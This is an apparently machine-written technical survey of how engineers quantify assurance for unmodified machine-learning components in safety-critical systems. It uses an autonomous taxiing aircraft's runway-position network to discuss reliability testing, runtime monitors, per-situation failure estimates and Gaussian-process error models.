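# Assuring machine-learning components with and without modifying the learned model

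## What it means to leave the learned model unmodified

Machine-learning components are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers now put them into cars and aircraft, and someone must justify trusting such a system before it enters service. Some methods for doing this change how developers build the component, for example by adding a safety constraint to the training. Others leave the trained network unchanged and test it, model its errors or monitor it from outside. An engineer who receives a network from a supplier, often without the training data, needs to know how much confidence anyone can quantify without modifying the network.

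### One network and the basic terms

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, studied an unmanned aircraft that taxis autonomously. A wing-mounted camera films the runway, and a convolutional neural network uses each 360 by 200 pixel frame to estimate the distance between the nose wheel and the runway centreline. The sign of the estimate shows which side of the centreline the wheel is on. A conventional controller steers using this estimate and a similar one of heading error. The network has about a hundred layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Industrial partners had trained it, and the researchers had no access to the training data.

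The learned model in this example is the function from images to distances that training produced. Its architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine it completely. The ML component is the part of the software that contains the learned model and its input and output processing, such as code that rescales the pixels. The deployed model is the version of the learned model that runs on the target hardware, after any conversion or compression. It can differ slightly from the model the developers tested, for instance because a conversion tool rounded the weights to fewer bits.

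Assurance is justified confidence that a component or system has the properties required of it. To quantify this confidence, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023; first published in conference proceedings in 2019) distinguishes assurance properties from assurance measures. An assurance property is a statement or quantity to assure, such as the proposition that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline, or the accuracy of the distance estimate. An assurance measure is a probability or distribution that expresses how confident one may be in the property. The measure is Pr(|d| < 2 m) for the proposition, where d is the true signed distance from the centreline, and the probability density of the estimation error for the accuracy.

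Some properties are themselves about a probability, such as "the chance of leaving the 2-metre band is below one in a thousand". Asaadi and colleagues (2020) give such a property a measure of either 0 or 1. This convention is a little awkward, because an assessor with limited data can reasonably be 90 per cent confident that a failure rate lies below a bound.

As Asaadi and colleagues point out, an accurate network does not guarantee that the aircraft will stay inside the 2-metre band. That depends on the whole aircraft, including the controller. If the controller responds too slowly, the aircraft can drift 3 metres off the line even while the network estimates the drift correctly.

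An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. Assurance measures contribute to this argument but do not replace it. A computer can recalculate a probability several times a second during taxiing, but the argument is meant to convince people, and the 2020 proposal was to revise it between missions. Other definitions emphasize evidence. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) also describe generating evidence that machine learning is safe enough for its intended use.

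Both definitions tie the claim to a particular use, which the following terms help describe. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers specify that the system works, such as dry runways in daylight. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the component's inputs in use, which includes, for example, how often glare or worn paint appears. Two aircraft with the same network and design domain can have different profiles, and therefore different failure rates. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data used to train or assess the model.

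### The remark of 2020 and older senses of the words

Asaadi and colleagues first use the word "intrusive" late in the 2020 paper, in the related-work section, where they compare their approach with another group's method for autonomous driving, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They call that method "intrusive in the sense that the ML component being built is modified" and add that their own quantification does not modify the ML components. They do not develop this passing remark into a theory, sort other methods by it or argue that leaving a component alone is better. They also do not say what the component is modified from. A component under construction has no finished earlier version, so "modified" presumably means that it comes out different from what ordinary training would have produced.

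Both words have an older use in computational uncertainty quantification, the study of how uncertain inputs spread through a numerical simulation. Najm (2009), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Polynomial Chaos Techniques in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, explains them for one family of techniques. Take a program that computes an output $u$ from uncertain parameters. The analyst writes the output as a series

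$$u \approx \sum_{k=0}^{P} u_k \Psi_k(\xi),$$

where $\xi$ stands for standard random variables, the $\Psi_k$ are fixed polynomials, and the coefficients $u_k$ determine the distribution of the output. On the non-intrusive route the analyst draws $N$ samples $\xi_j$, runs the original program for each to get $u_j$, and estimates every coefficient by an average:

$$u_k \approx \frac{1}{\langle \Psi_k^2 \rangle}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u_j \Psi_k(\xi_j).$$

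With a non-intrusive method, the analyst treats the program as a black box. With an intrusive method, the analyst substitutes the series into the governing equations, derives new equations for the coefficients, and writes a new solver for them.

The amount of computation each method needs depends on the number of uncertain inputs, $n$, and the highest polynomial order, $p$. The series has $(n+p)!/(n!\,p!)$ terms, so ten inputs and third-order polynomials give 286 coefficients. The intrusive method computes all of them by solving the enlarged system once. A non-intrusive calculation on a full grid takes $(p+1)^n$ runs of the original program, which is over a million in the same case. Random sampling avoids this exponential growth, but its error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of runs.

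The 2020 remark may have taken its vocabulary directly from here, but this is undocumented. Asaadi and colleagues give no origin for the word, and they cite Najm's review only on obtaining probabilities from a model of the physical system. The analogy is also imperfect. In simulation, both routes approximate the same distribution for the same physical system, and an engineer can choose between them largely by the resources each requires. Intrusive assurance of a machine-learning component, however, produces a different component with different errors.

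Giraldi, Litvinenko and colleagues (2013), in *To be or not to be intrusive?*, argue that people apply the label "intrusive" prematurely even in the field it comes from. They count a method as intrusive if its user has to modify the original software, which depends on the software's interface. Most solvers are iterative. If the interface lets a user run a single iteration on a trial solution, the user can solve the coupled equations with the existing solver unchanged, even though those equations are supposed to require new software. *Solvers and precondtioners based on Gauss-Seidel and Jacobi algorithms* (2019) treats intrusiveness as a matter of degree for a similar reason, because some schemes for solving the coupled system reuse more of the existing solver than others.

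If a supplier's component exposes its neural network's activations, the intermediate values the network computes for each input, an assessor can monitor them without changing the component. If it exposes only final outputs, someone must first alter the component's software, but the learned model can stay unmodified.

In dataset auditing, the distinction depends on whether the dataset is modified. In *SoK*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call a method for detecting unauthorised training intrusive if it alters the original dataset, for instance by adding a hidden watermark, and non-intrusive if it does not.

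### Four questions to ask of a method

Since the label depends so much on what counts as the thing modified, it helps to ask four separate yes-or-no questions about any assurance method:

- Does it change the training, meaning the data, the objective or the procedure?
- Does it change the weights of the learned model?
- Does it change what the system does with the outputs?
- Does it read the model's internals?

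An intrusive method changes the learned model or how its developers train it, so a method is intrusive if the answer to the question about training or the question about weights is yes. A non-intrusive method leaves the learned model as it is, though it may read the model's internals. The table shows the answers for a test on held-out data (data the developers kept out of training), a mathematical proof about a fixed network, a wrapper, and training under a constraint. A wrapper is software around an unchanged model that adds an uncertainty figure or withholds some outputs.

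| Method | Changes the training? | Changes the weights? | Changes what the system does with the outputs? | Reads the internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | No | No | No | No |
| Formal proof about a fixed network | No | No | No | Yes |
| Wrapper that withholds outputs | No | No | Yes | Depends on the wrapper |
| Constrained training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A change in training normally changes the weights, but a team can also change the weights without rerunning the original training, for example by pruning connections from a finished network. *Landseer* (2026), a framework for combining defences for machine-learning models, distinguishes during-training techniques, which take a dataset and an architecture and produce a trained model, from post-training techniques, which take a trained model and produce a modified one. In practice, changing the original training requires the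 developer's pipeline and usually its data, which the researchers who worked on the taxiing aircraft did not have.

Some methods leave the learned model unmodified but still change the component's outputs. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a supervisor that computes an uncertainty u(i) for each input i and accepts the input only if u(i) is below a threshold t. The engineer sets t on validation data so that, under similar conditions, the supervisor rejects no more than an acceptable share of harmless inputs.

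In a hypothetical example, a network misreads 50 of 1,000 runway images, and its supervisor rejects 100 images, including 40 of the misread ones. Of the 900 answers delivered, 10 are wrong, so the error rate of delivered answers falls from 5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. The learned model still makes as many errors as before, and the aircraft now needs a fallback for the 100 images that get no answer. Evaluating the network and its supervisor separately would miss this trade-off between fewer errors and fewer answers, which is why *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* proposes metrics for the pair.

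One way to supply the missing answer is run-time assurance, an architecture in which a monitor hands control to a trusted backup when the system is at risk of violating a safety condition. Asaadi and colleagues use the term more loosely, for checking whether a system satisfies its specified properties as it runs. The four questions also give a mixed result for their own work. Calculating the assurance measure changes nothing, but on the aircraft they translated it into commands to stop, slow down or continue, which alters the system's behavior.

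### Non-intrusive methods can look inside

The formal proof in the table requires access to every weight but modifies none of them, so "non-intrusive" and "black-box" should not be used as synonyms. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query a system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as activations, and white-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients, including the ability to fine-tune the model. These categories describe what an assessor is able to do. Intrusiveness depends on what the method does, so an assessor with permission to fine-tune a network may still use a non-intrusive method that only reads it.

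A monitor can also read a network's internals while the system runs. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) describes one that does this at a chosen layer. The method first constructs regions of activation values that enclose the network's correct decisions, and others that enclose its incorrect ones. The monitor then runs in parallel with the network, without changing what it computes, and checks where the activations for each new input fall. It accepts the output if they lie only in a region of correct behaviour, and returns "uncertainty" if they lie where the two kinds of region overlap.

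Conversely, some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an interface that doesn't show the weights, so a customer can change a learned model without being able to look inside it.

The names of the access levels also vary between papers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, defines grey-box access as having the logs, prompts and configuration of a deployed system without the model's internals. An assessor who can see activations but not logs would have grey-box access only under the 2024 definition. The term "read access", meaning permission to inspect weights or internal activations without changing them, avoids this ambiguity.

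### Measuring dependability and raising it

A test result can raise or lower people's confidence in a network without improving the network. Suppose a network misclassifies a tenth of images. After finding 10 errors in 100 test images, an assessor could place the error rate between roughly 5 and 18 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 1,000 errors in 10,000 images, the range narrows to between 9.4 and 10.6 per cent, but the network's actual error rate has not changed.

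Dependability engineers had a vocabulary for this before deep learning. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues group the means of attaining dependability into four kinds. Fault prevention keeps faults from arising, fault tolerance avoids failures despite them, fault removal reduces their number and severity, and fault forecasting estimates how many are present and what they are likely to cause. The first two provide the ability to deliver a service people can trust, and the last two aim at confidence in that ability. Fault removal arguably also contributes to the ability itself, since repairing a fault improves the system.

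On this scheme, held-out testing is forecasting, constrained training is an attempt at prevention, and the wrapper is a form of tolerance. The wrapper shows that a non-intrusive method can do more than measure, because it makes the delivered outputs more dependable without changing any weights. Conversely, a developer can change the training purely to make a network easier to analyse, and gain confidence in it without making it more accurate.

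Measurement and modification also alternate in ordinary development. In the lifecycle that Ashmore and colleagues describe, verification follows training, and when a non-intrusive test or a check of a formal property fails, developers modify the model by returning to the data or the learning stage. Measurement can continue in service as well. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), which also uses autonomous taxiing as its example, derives safety indicators and uses the measurements to revise the risk assessment behind the safety case. If the revised assessment shows a higher risk than the original case claimed, leaving the learned model unmodified means accepting that risk, restricting where the aircraft may taxi, or adding protection around the model.

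## Estimating the failure rate of an unchanged model by testing

The most direct way to estimate an unmodified network's failure rate is to run it on inputs like those it will receive in service and count how often it fails. The engineer can do this without the weights or the training data, but needs many correctly labelled inputs. No one can collect enough of them to confirm the lowest failure rates in aviation.

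### The test and the zero-failure formula

Before testing, the assessor decides what counts as a failure, the highest acceptable failure rate $p$, and the confidence required. For the runway network, a failure might be a distance estimate that is wrong by more than 1 metre. Some errors matter more than others. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of traffic lights, where labelling a red light green is a safety failure but labelling a green light red only affects performance.

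The assessor then draws test inputs at random from the operational profile, so that each condition appears about as often as it does in operation. A test set with equal numbers of dry and wet runways would give the wrong failure rate for an airport that is usually dry. Finally, the assessor runs the frozen model on these inputs, preferably in its deployed version. If the team repairs the network after a failure, the assessor restarts the count with new inputs, because reusing a test set makes the model look more reliable than it is.

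Suppose that each input independently has probability $p$ of causing a failure. The probability of $n$ tests without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The assessor wants this to be no larger than a small number $\delta$, where $1-\delta$ is the required confidence. Taking logarithms of $(1-p)^n \le \delta$, and reversing the inequality because $\ln(1-p)$ is negative, gives the smallest sufficient number of tests:

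$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For 95 per cent confidence and a rate of 1 in 1,000, this is $-2.9957 / -0.0010005 = 2994.2$, so the assessor needs 2,995 tests without a failure. For 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs 29,956. When $p$ is small, $n$ is close to $3/p$ at 95 per cent confidence and $4.6/p$ at 99 per cent. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the same multiples for demands and for hours of operation. A single failure raises the requirement for the 1-in-1,000 claim from 2,995 to about 4,740 tests.

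The 95 per cent means that a network with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass at most one such test in twenty. Ladkin and Littlewood describe it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the condition. This is a stronger statement and requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate before testing. The two readings almost coincide if the assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, but they can differ a lot if there was good reason beforehand to expect a poor network.

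The test also often rejects networks that meet the requirement. A network that fails once in 2,000 inputs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. A supplier who wants a 95 per cent chance of passing needs a network that fails about once in 58,000 inputs.

### Rates near one in a billion hours

For software that runs continuously, the same calculation works with hours in place of inputs. To claim a rate of one failure in a billion hours at 95 per cent confidence, testers need about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one machine about 342,000 years.

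Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a 10-hour mission, or a mean time to failure $\mu$ of about $10^{10}$ hours. If $n$ copies run in parallel and the test stops at the $r$-th failure, the expected duration is $\mu r/n$. Even with 10,000 copies and $r=1$, that is 114 years. A test that stops at the first failure is also poor at distinguishing good systems from bad ones. To tell the required system from one ten times worse, with a 5 per cent chance of rejecting the good one and a 1 per cent chance of accepting the bad one, the test must continue until the third failure, which raises the expected duration to 342 years.

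Systems that receive inputs infrequently are an exception. If a system receives $K$ inputs per unit of time in service, and testing one input takes time $R$, then demonstrating a failure probability $P$ over a mission of length $t$ takes roughly $RKt/P$. Demonstrating that a system meets Butler and Finelli's requirement takes 1.14 million years with 10 inputs a second and a tenth of a second per test, but 1.32 years with one input a day and equally fast tests. A runway camera produces many frames a second, so this exception does not apply to the taxiing aircraft. As Butler and Finelli note, testers must also determine whether each answer was correct, which can take longer than running the program.

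They examine two apparent ways around the problem. The first is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as developers remove bugs. In one experiment, removing the first bugs reduced a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once developers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing.

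The second is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail together is about $3\times10^{-12}$ per execution, or $10^{-8}$ per hour at one execution a second. Without independence, the hourly figure could be as high as $10^{-2}$. The assessor would then have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Networks trained on similar images could easily fail together too, for example under the same glare.

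Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a more modest reliability requirement or give up quantifying reliability by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

Another option is to keep the strict target for the system and set a less strict one for the component. Dong and colleagues do this with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures cause an accident. If an accident requires the network and a backup to fail together, and each fails once in 10,000 demands, the joint probability is one in 100 million. Adding a monitor and backup can thus make the network's target loose enough to check by testing. However, multiplying the probabilities again assumes that the failures are independent. Using a different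 kind of sensor for the backup makes independence more plausible but doesn't prove it.

Another reply is to count evidence from outside the test. Ladkin and Littlewood write that statistical evaluation alone is rarely sufficient, and point to work by Strigini and Povyakalo that combines test results with evidence that the software contains no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to do this without inventing a full prior. Suppose that analysis makes an assessor 90 per cent sure, before testing, that the software never fails. The assessor keeps this one belief and assumes the worst about everything else, which here means placing the other 10 per cent of probability just above the target rate $p$. After $n$ failure-free tests, the probability that the software misses its target is at most

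$$\frac{0.1\,(1-p)^n}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-p)^n}.$$

For a target of 1 in 1,000, this probability falls to 5 per cent after 747 tests instead of 2,995. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, it still takes about 750 million hours of testing, or 85,000 years. The prior reduces the testing needed by a factor of four, but the shortfall is a factor of many thousands, so the prior is enough to support the claim only if it already contains nearly all the confidence needed. It is also hard to see how anyone could be 90 per cent sure that an image classifier never fails. A belief that its failure rate is probably below some small value is more realistic, and Dong and colleagues offer their method partly as a source of such prior knowledge.

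### The reliability assessment model

Ordinary testing gets one result from each labelled input. The reliability assessment model of Dong and colleagues also tests the network on many small variations of that input. It applies to a classifier that someone has already trained and leaves the weights alone. The quantity to estimate is $\lambda$, the probability that the network misclassifies the next random input in service. The assessor divides the input space into $m$ small cells and writes

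$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i,$$

where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the steps on labelled points in a unit square, a dataset from a Siemens Mobility challenge.

1. **Divide the input space.** Each cell should be small enough that everything in it has the same true label. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so cells with sides of 0.004 suffice, and there are 250 × 250 of them.
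2. **Estimate the operational profile.** Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps together. The density at a cell's centre times the cell's area gives $\mathrm{Op}_i$. Refitting the density to resampled data gives its variance.
3. **Estimate the failure probability in each cell.** The assessor runs the network on random inputs from the cell and counts the share of wrong labels. If the cell contains labelled data, that data supplies the true label. If it is empty, the assessor uses whichever label the network itself predicts most often there. A cell with conflicting labels gets $\lambda_i = 1$, the most cautious value.
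4. **Combine the estimates and their uncertainties.** If all the estimates are independent, the mean is $\sum \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Op}_i]$ and the variance is

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i] + \mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i].$$

An upper bound at 97.5 per cent confidence is the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations.

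The estimated failure probability for the example is 0.004891, with an upper bound of 0.004899. The published variance is 0.000004, but the bound follows only if that number is the standard deviation. If it were the variance, the bound would be about 0.0088.

A larger concern is that the network's error on ordinary test points was 0.018, nearly four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's robustness. The treatment of empty cells may also contribute, because their "true" labels come from the network's own predictions. An empty cell in which the network misclassifies every input therefore counts as perfect. If the test points are a fair sample of the operational profile, 0.018 estimates the same quantity without this problem.

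Images have far too many dimensions for a full grid of cells, so Dong and colleagues train a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers. They estimate the profile in that smaller space. They then put a cell around each image, test a random selection of $k$ cells, and average their failure probabilities, weighted by the estimated profile. Because failures within a cell can be very rare, they use a sampling method that estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones.

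They applied this to handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they compared a normally trained network with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training is an intrusive method in which developers train the network on images altered to cause errors.

| Network | Error on test set | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
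| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For CIFAR-10, a different network is better on each measure. The estimate for the normally trained network is high because random noise within a cell often changes its classification. This matters in service only if real images vary in that way. Dong and colleagues assume that inputs are spread uniformly within a cell, but acknowledge that natural variations such as lighting may follow other distributions.

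The weighting for images also appears to count the operational profile twice. If the images come from the profile, random selection already picks common conditions more often, and the weights then increase their influence further. Suppose fog makes up 10 per cent of operation and clear weather 90 per cent, and the two occupy equal volumes of the compressed space. Fog would contribute only about 1.2 per cent of the weighted average. This could partly explain the very low MNIST estimates.

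Two further case studies used robots. In a simulated underwater inspection, a network recognised six kinds of object, including a pipe and a docking cage. Adversarial training reduced the estimated failure probability, but mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for object detection, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. On a physical ground robot that recognised traffic signs, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues warn, based on this case, that adversarial training can reduce reliability if it lowers accuracy too much. They also assessed a medical decision tree with 11 inputs, where their estimate agreed with one from 100,000 plain random samples. This agreement is good evidence for the sampling technique, but it doesn't show that the profile or the labels were right.

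Dong and colleagues acknowledge problems with their other assumptions. The data may not represent the operational profile, since developers often collect balanced training sets. The distance between classes is hard to estimate. The rule for empty cells requires the network to beat random guessing in every cell, which is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions. Independence between the estimates is hard to justify, and the version for images ignores the uncertainty in the profile and in each cell's result. They doubt that any model with weaker assumptions is equally rigorous. The zero-failure test is arguably a counterexample, because it only requires inputs that are independent, correctly labelled and drawn from the profile, although it needs a large number of them.

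### CUBICS and field data

A single failure rate can hide a condition in which the network performs badly. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore keeps a separate estimate for each situation within the operational design domain. Some of the data is intended to come from shadow mode, in which the network runs on a vehicle in service without influencing the vehicle's behaviour.

A situation is one combination of context values. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. Within each, Herd and colleagues assume a roughly constant failure probability and count successes $r$ and failures $s$. They express the evidence in subjective logic, a calculus that separates belief from uncertainty:

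$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}, \qquad E = b + a\,u.$$

Here $b$ is the belief that the component works, $u$ is the uncertainty, $a$ is the success probability assumed before any evidence, and $E$ is the resulting estimate. The constant $W$, normally 2, sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. The method is Bayesian updating of a beta distribution in a different notation. With $a = 0.5$, five detections and 17 misses give $b = 5/24$, $u = 2/24$ and an estimate of 0.25.

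Sometimes the vehicle cannot identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns 80 per cent probability to rain and 20 per cent to dry weather, one failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The method then averages the estimates for the different situations, weighting each by the probability of that situation.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles with eight known failure rates. The estimates converged towards the true values but stayed more uncertain for rare situations. They then tested an object detector, YOLOv12, on photographs from the driving dataset BDD100K. It found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, so its overall recall (the share of people it found) was 0.653. The estimated recall was 0.650 in clear daylight, 0.581 on rainy nights, and 0.25 in fog at dawn or dusk. Only 22 people appeared in that last situation, so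 they hardly affected the overall figure. Combining the estimates for each situation gave the same overall recall as pooling all the data, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because the combined estimate also reflects the scarce evidence in some situations and doubt about how often each one occurs.

The choice of prior mattered little where data was plentiful. Changing $a$ from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the clear-daylight estimate only from 0.6499 to 0.6503, but moved the foggy one from 0.217 to 0.283. Herd and colleagues also moved evidence from clear days into other situations to imitate a faulty weather classifier. They conclude that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false precision. However, their own formulas suggest that the mistakes can create false precision in rare situations. If 1 per cent of the clear-daylight cases were placed in the foggy category,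 its estimated recall would double to 0.51 while its uncertainty fell from 0.083 to 0.030.

This evaluation used no real shadow-mode data. Herd and colleagues also note that the number of situations multiplies with each new context dimension. Ten dimensions with four values each would give over a million situations, most of them with no data. The method weights old and new evidence equally, even if the network's performance has since drifted, and it cannot cover conditions left out of the design domain.

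### How the estimate goes wrong

A failure rate estimated by testing can be wrong for service if the test set has a different mix of conditions. Suppose a network misreads 1 in 10,000 images of dry runways and 1 in 50 images of wet ones. If 5 per cent of test images show wet runways, the overall failure rate is 0.11 per cent. At an airport where 20 per cent of images show wet runways, it is 0.41 per cent. The assessor can detect the mismatch by comparing how often each condition occurs in the service logs and in the test set, which requires no labels for the network's task. If the failure rate within each condition is unchanged, the assessor can reweight the old results to match the conditions in service.

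Unrecorded conditions are harder to catch. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that its developers were sure did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. They also describe an input that puts a program into maintenance mode. If that input never occurs in the historical data but does occur in the new application, the old failure rate is wrong even if the profiles otherwise match. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that the profiles be identical, not just similar.

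**The samples depend on each other.** Consecutive video frames are almost identical. Suppose 3,000 failure-free frames come from 30 taxi runs of 100 frames each. If the frames within a run are effectively copies, the assessor has only 30 independent tests, and the 95 per cent bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 per cent to 9.5 per cent. With $m$ frames per run and a correlation $\rho$ between the results within a run, $n$ frames give about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Failures that cluster in a few runs, with none in the rest, are a sign of this dependence. Dong and colleagues reduce it by counting only the frame in which an object first appears. The 22 people in the foggy photographs may also be dependent samples, since several may come from one picture.

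Memory retained from one test can also affect the next. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the Linux kernel is designed to leave part of its memory uncleared at start-up, so successive runs are not strictly independent. An ML component that tracks objects from frame to frame has a similar problem if the tester doesn't reset it between tests.

A test may include too few examples of a rare situation to reveal a high failure rate in it. Suppose that one input in 1,000 shows a particular kind of worn marking, and the network misreads one in 20 of these. A test of 2,995 inputs would contain about three such images, and the network would have an 86 per cent chance of reading all three correctly. The overall claim of 1 in 1,000 could still be true, but an aircraft that spends an afternoon on the worn runway faces a failure rate fifty times higher. An assessor can spot this problem by breaking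 the results down by situation and looking for small counts. Even 22 failure-free tests only bound the rate in that situation at about 13 per cent. The remedy is to test the rare situation separately and then weight its result by how often it occurs.

The zero-failure formula assumes that the tester notices every failure and raises no false alarms. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail about 30 times in 2,995 tests, but anyone who inspects those apparent failures will find that the network was right. Missed failures are harder to discover because they are recorded as successes. If the checking process catches only 80 per cent of failures, a test with no recorded failures supports a bound of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000. The assessor therefore also has to relabel a random sample of the apparent successes, preferably with a person or sensor that played no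 part in the original labelling. This is especially important in shadow mode, where software will often have to judge the outputs and may miss the same pedestrian in the fog as the network.

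## Modelling the errors of an unchanged component, on a taxiing aircraft

A failure rate describes how a network performs on average, but during taxiing it is often more useful to know how far to trust the estimate from the latest camera image. An engineer can work this out by building a separate model of the network's errors, without changing the network. Asaadi, Denney and Pai did this first for the network's position estimate and then for the whole aircraft. Other groups have analysed similar centreline-tracking systems from the outside with quite different methods.

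### A Gaussian process for the position error

In 2019, Asaadi and colleagues treated the network as a position sensor and set out to quantify its accuracy. They left out precision, the spread of repeated measurements, because a trained network always returns the same output for the same image. They also left out robustness to abnormal inputs and stability, which is how much the error drifts along a sequence of images.

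A Gaussian process, a kind of statistical model, predicts the network's error on a new image from its errors on images where the error is known. The model assumes that nearby images have similar errors, and its uncertainty grows as the new image gets further from the known ones.

Gaussian processes work poorly on inputs as large as raw images, so the researchers instead use the activations of the network's first fully connected layer after the convolutional layers. They compress these activations with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. They then group the images into clusters and select samples from the clusters.

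Let $X$ be the compressed features of the selected images and $E$ the network's known errors on them. Let $X'$ be the features of new images and $E'$ the unknown errors. The covariance between the errors on two images with features $x$ and $x'$ is

$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error before any data, and $\ell$ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The matrix $K(A,B)$ contains this covariance for every pair of images from $A$ and $B$. If all the errors are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, conditioning on the known ones gives

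$$E' \mid X, X', E \sim \mathcal{N}\big(K(X',X)K(X,X)^{-1}E,\;\; K(X',X') - K(X',X)K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,X')\big).$$

The 2019 preprint omits the factor $K(X',X)$ from the subtracted term, apparently a misprint. Without that factor, the matrices generally don't have matching sizes. With 600 known images and one new image, for example, the formula would subtract a column of 600 numbers from a single number.

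Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 metre and the error is known for only one image, on which the network's estimate was 0.5 metres too high. If the error on a new image has a correlation of 0.9 with the known error, the predicted error is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ metres and its variance is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so its standard deviation is 0.44 metres. If the network now estimates that the aircraft is 1.2 metres from the centreline, the true distance is probably about 0.75 metres, and there is a 99.8 per cent chance that the aircraft is within 2 metres. If the correlation is only 0.1, the standard deviation is nearly 1 metre and that chance falls to 80 per cent.

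The formula for the variance doesn't contain $E$, so once the engineer has chosen $\sigma$ and $\ell$, the stated uncertainty depends only on how close the new image is to the known ones, not on how well the network did on them. The variance also can't exceed $\sigma^2$. For an image unlike anything in the sample, the Gaussian process predicts an error of zero, give or take $\sigma$, even if the network is wrong by several times that amount.

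### How well it predicted the error

The data came from a flight simulator in which the researchers could change the weather and the time of day. The network had been trained on images taken at noon in clear weather. The researchers ran it on 5,600 samples from clear and overcast noons and used 600 of these to train the Gaussian process. They then tested it on unseen samples from those two conditions, and on samples taken in fog at noon and in clear weather at 6 pm.

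In the familiar conditions, 68 per cent of the network's actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91 per cent within two. A correct Gaussian model would give about 68 and 95 per cent. Asaadi and colleagues call this reasonably accurate, and for typical errors it is. But 9 per cent of errors fell outside two standard deviations instead of the expected 4.6 per cent, so large errors, which matter most to a safety claim, were about twice as common as the model implied.

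The failures were also concentrated. In one run of about 1,200 samples at a clear noon, the Gaussian process gave very wide uncertainty bands for roughly the first 350, and some actual errors still fell outside them. It predicted the error well for the rest of the run. The researchers suspect that the 600 training samples did not represent the part of the environment where the run began well enough. Both the network and the Gaussian process had been trained on this weather and light, so predictions can be unreliable on one stretch of runway even when average coverage in that condition is good.

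The standard deviations were noticeably larger in fog and in the evening. The researchers suggest distrusting the network whenever the current standard deviation exceeds the upper end of the normal range for familiar conditions. They report coverage only for familiar conditions, so the results support using the Gaussian process to detect unfamiliar images but don't show that its predicted errors are accurate for those images.

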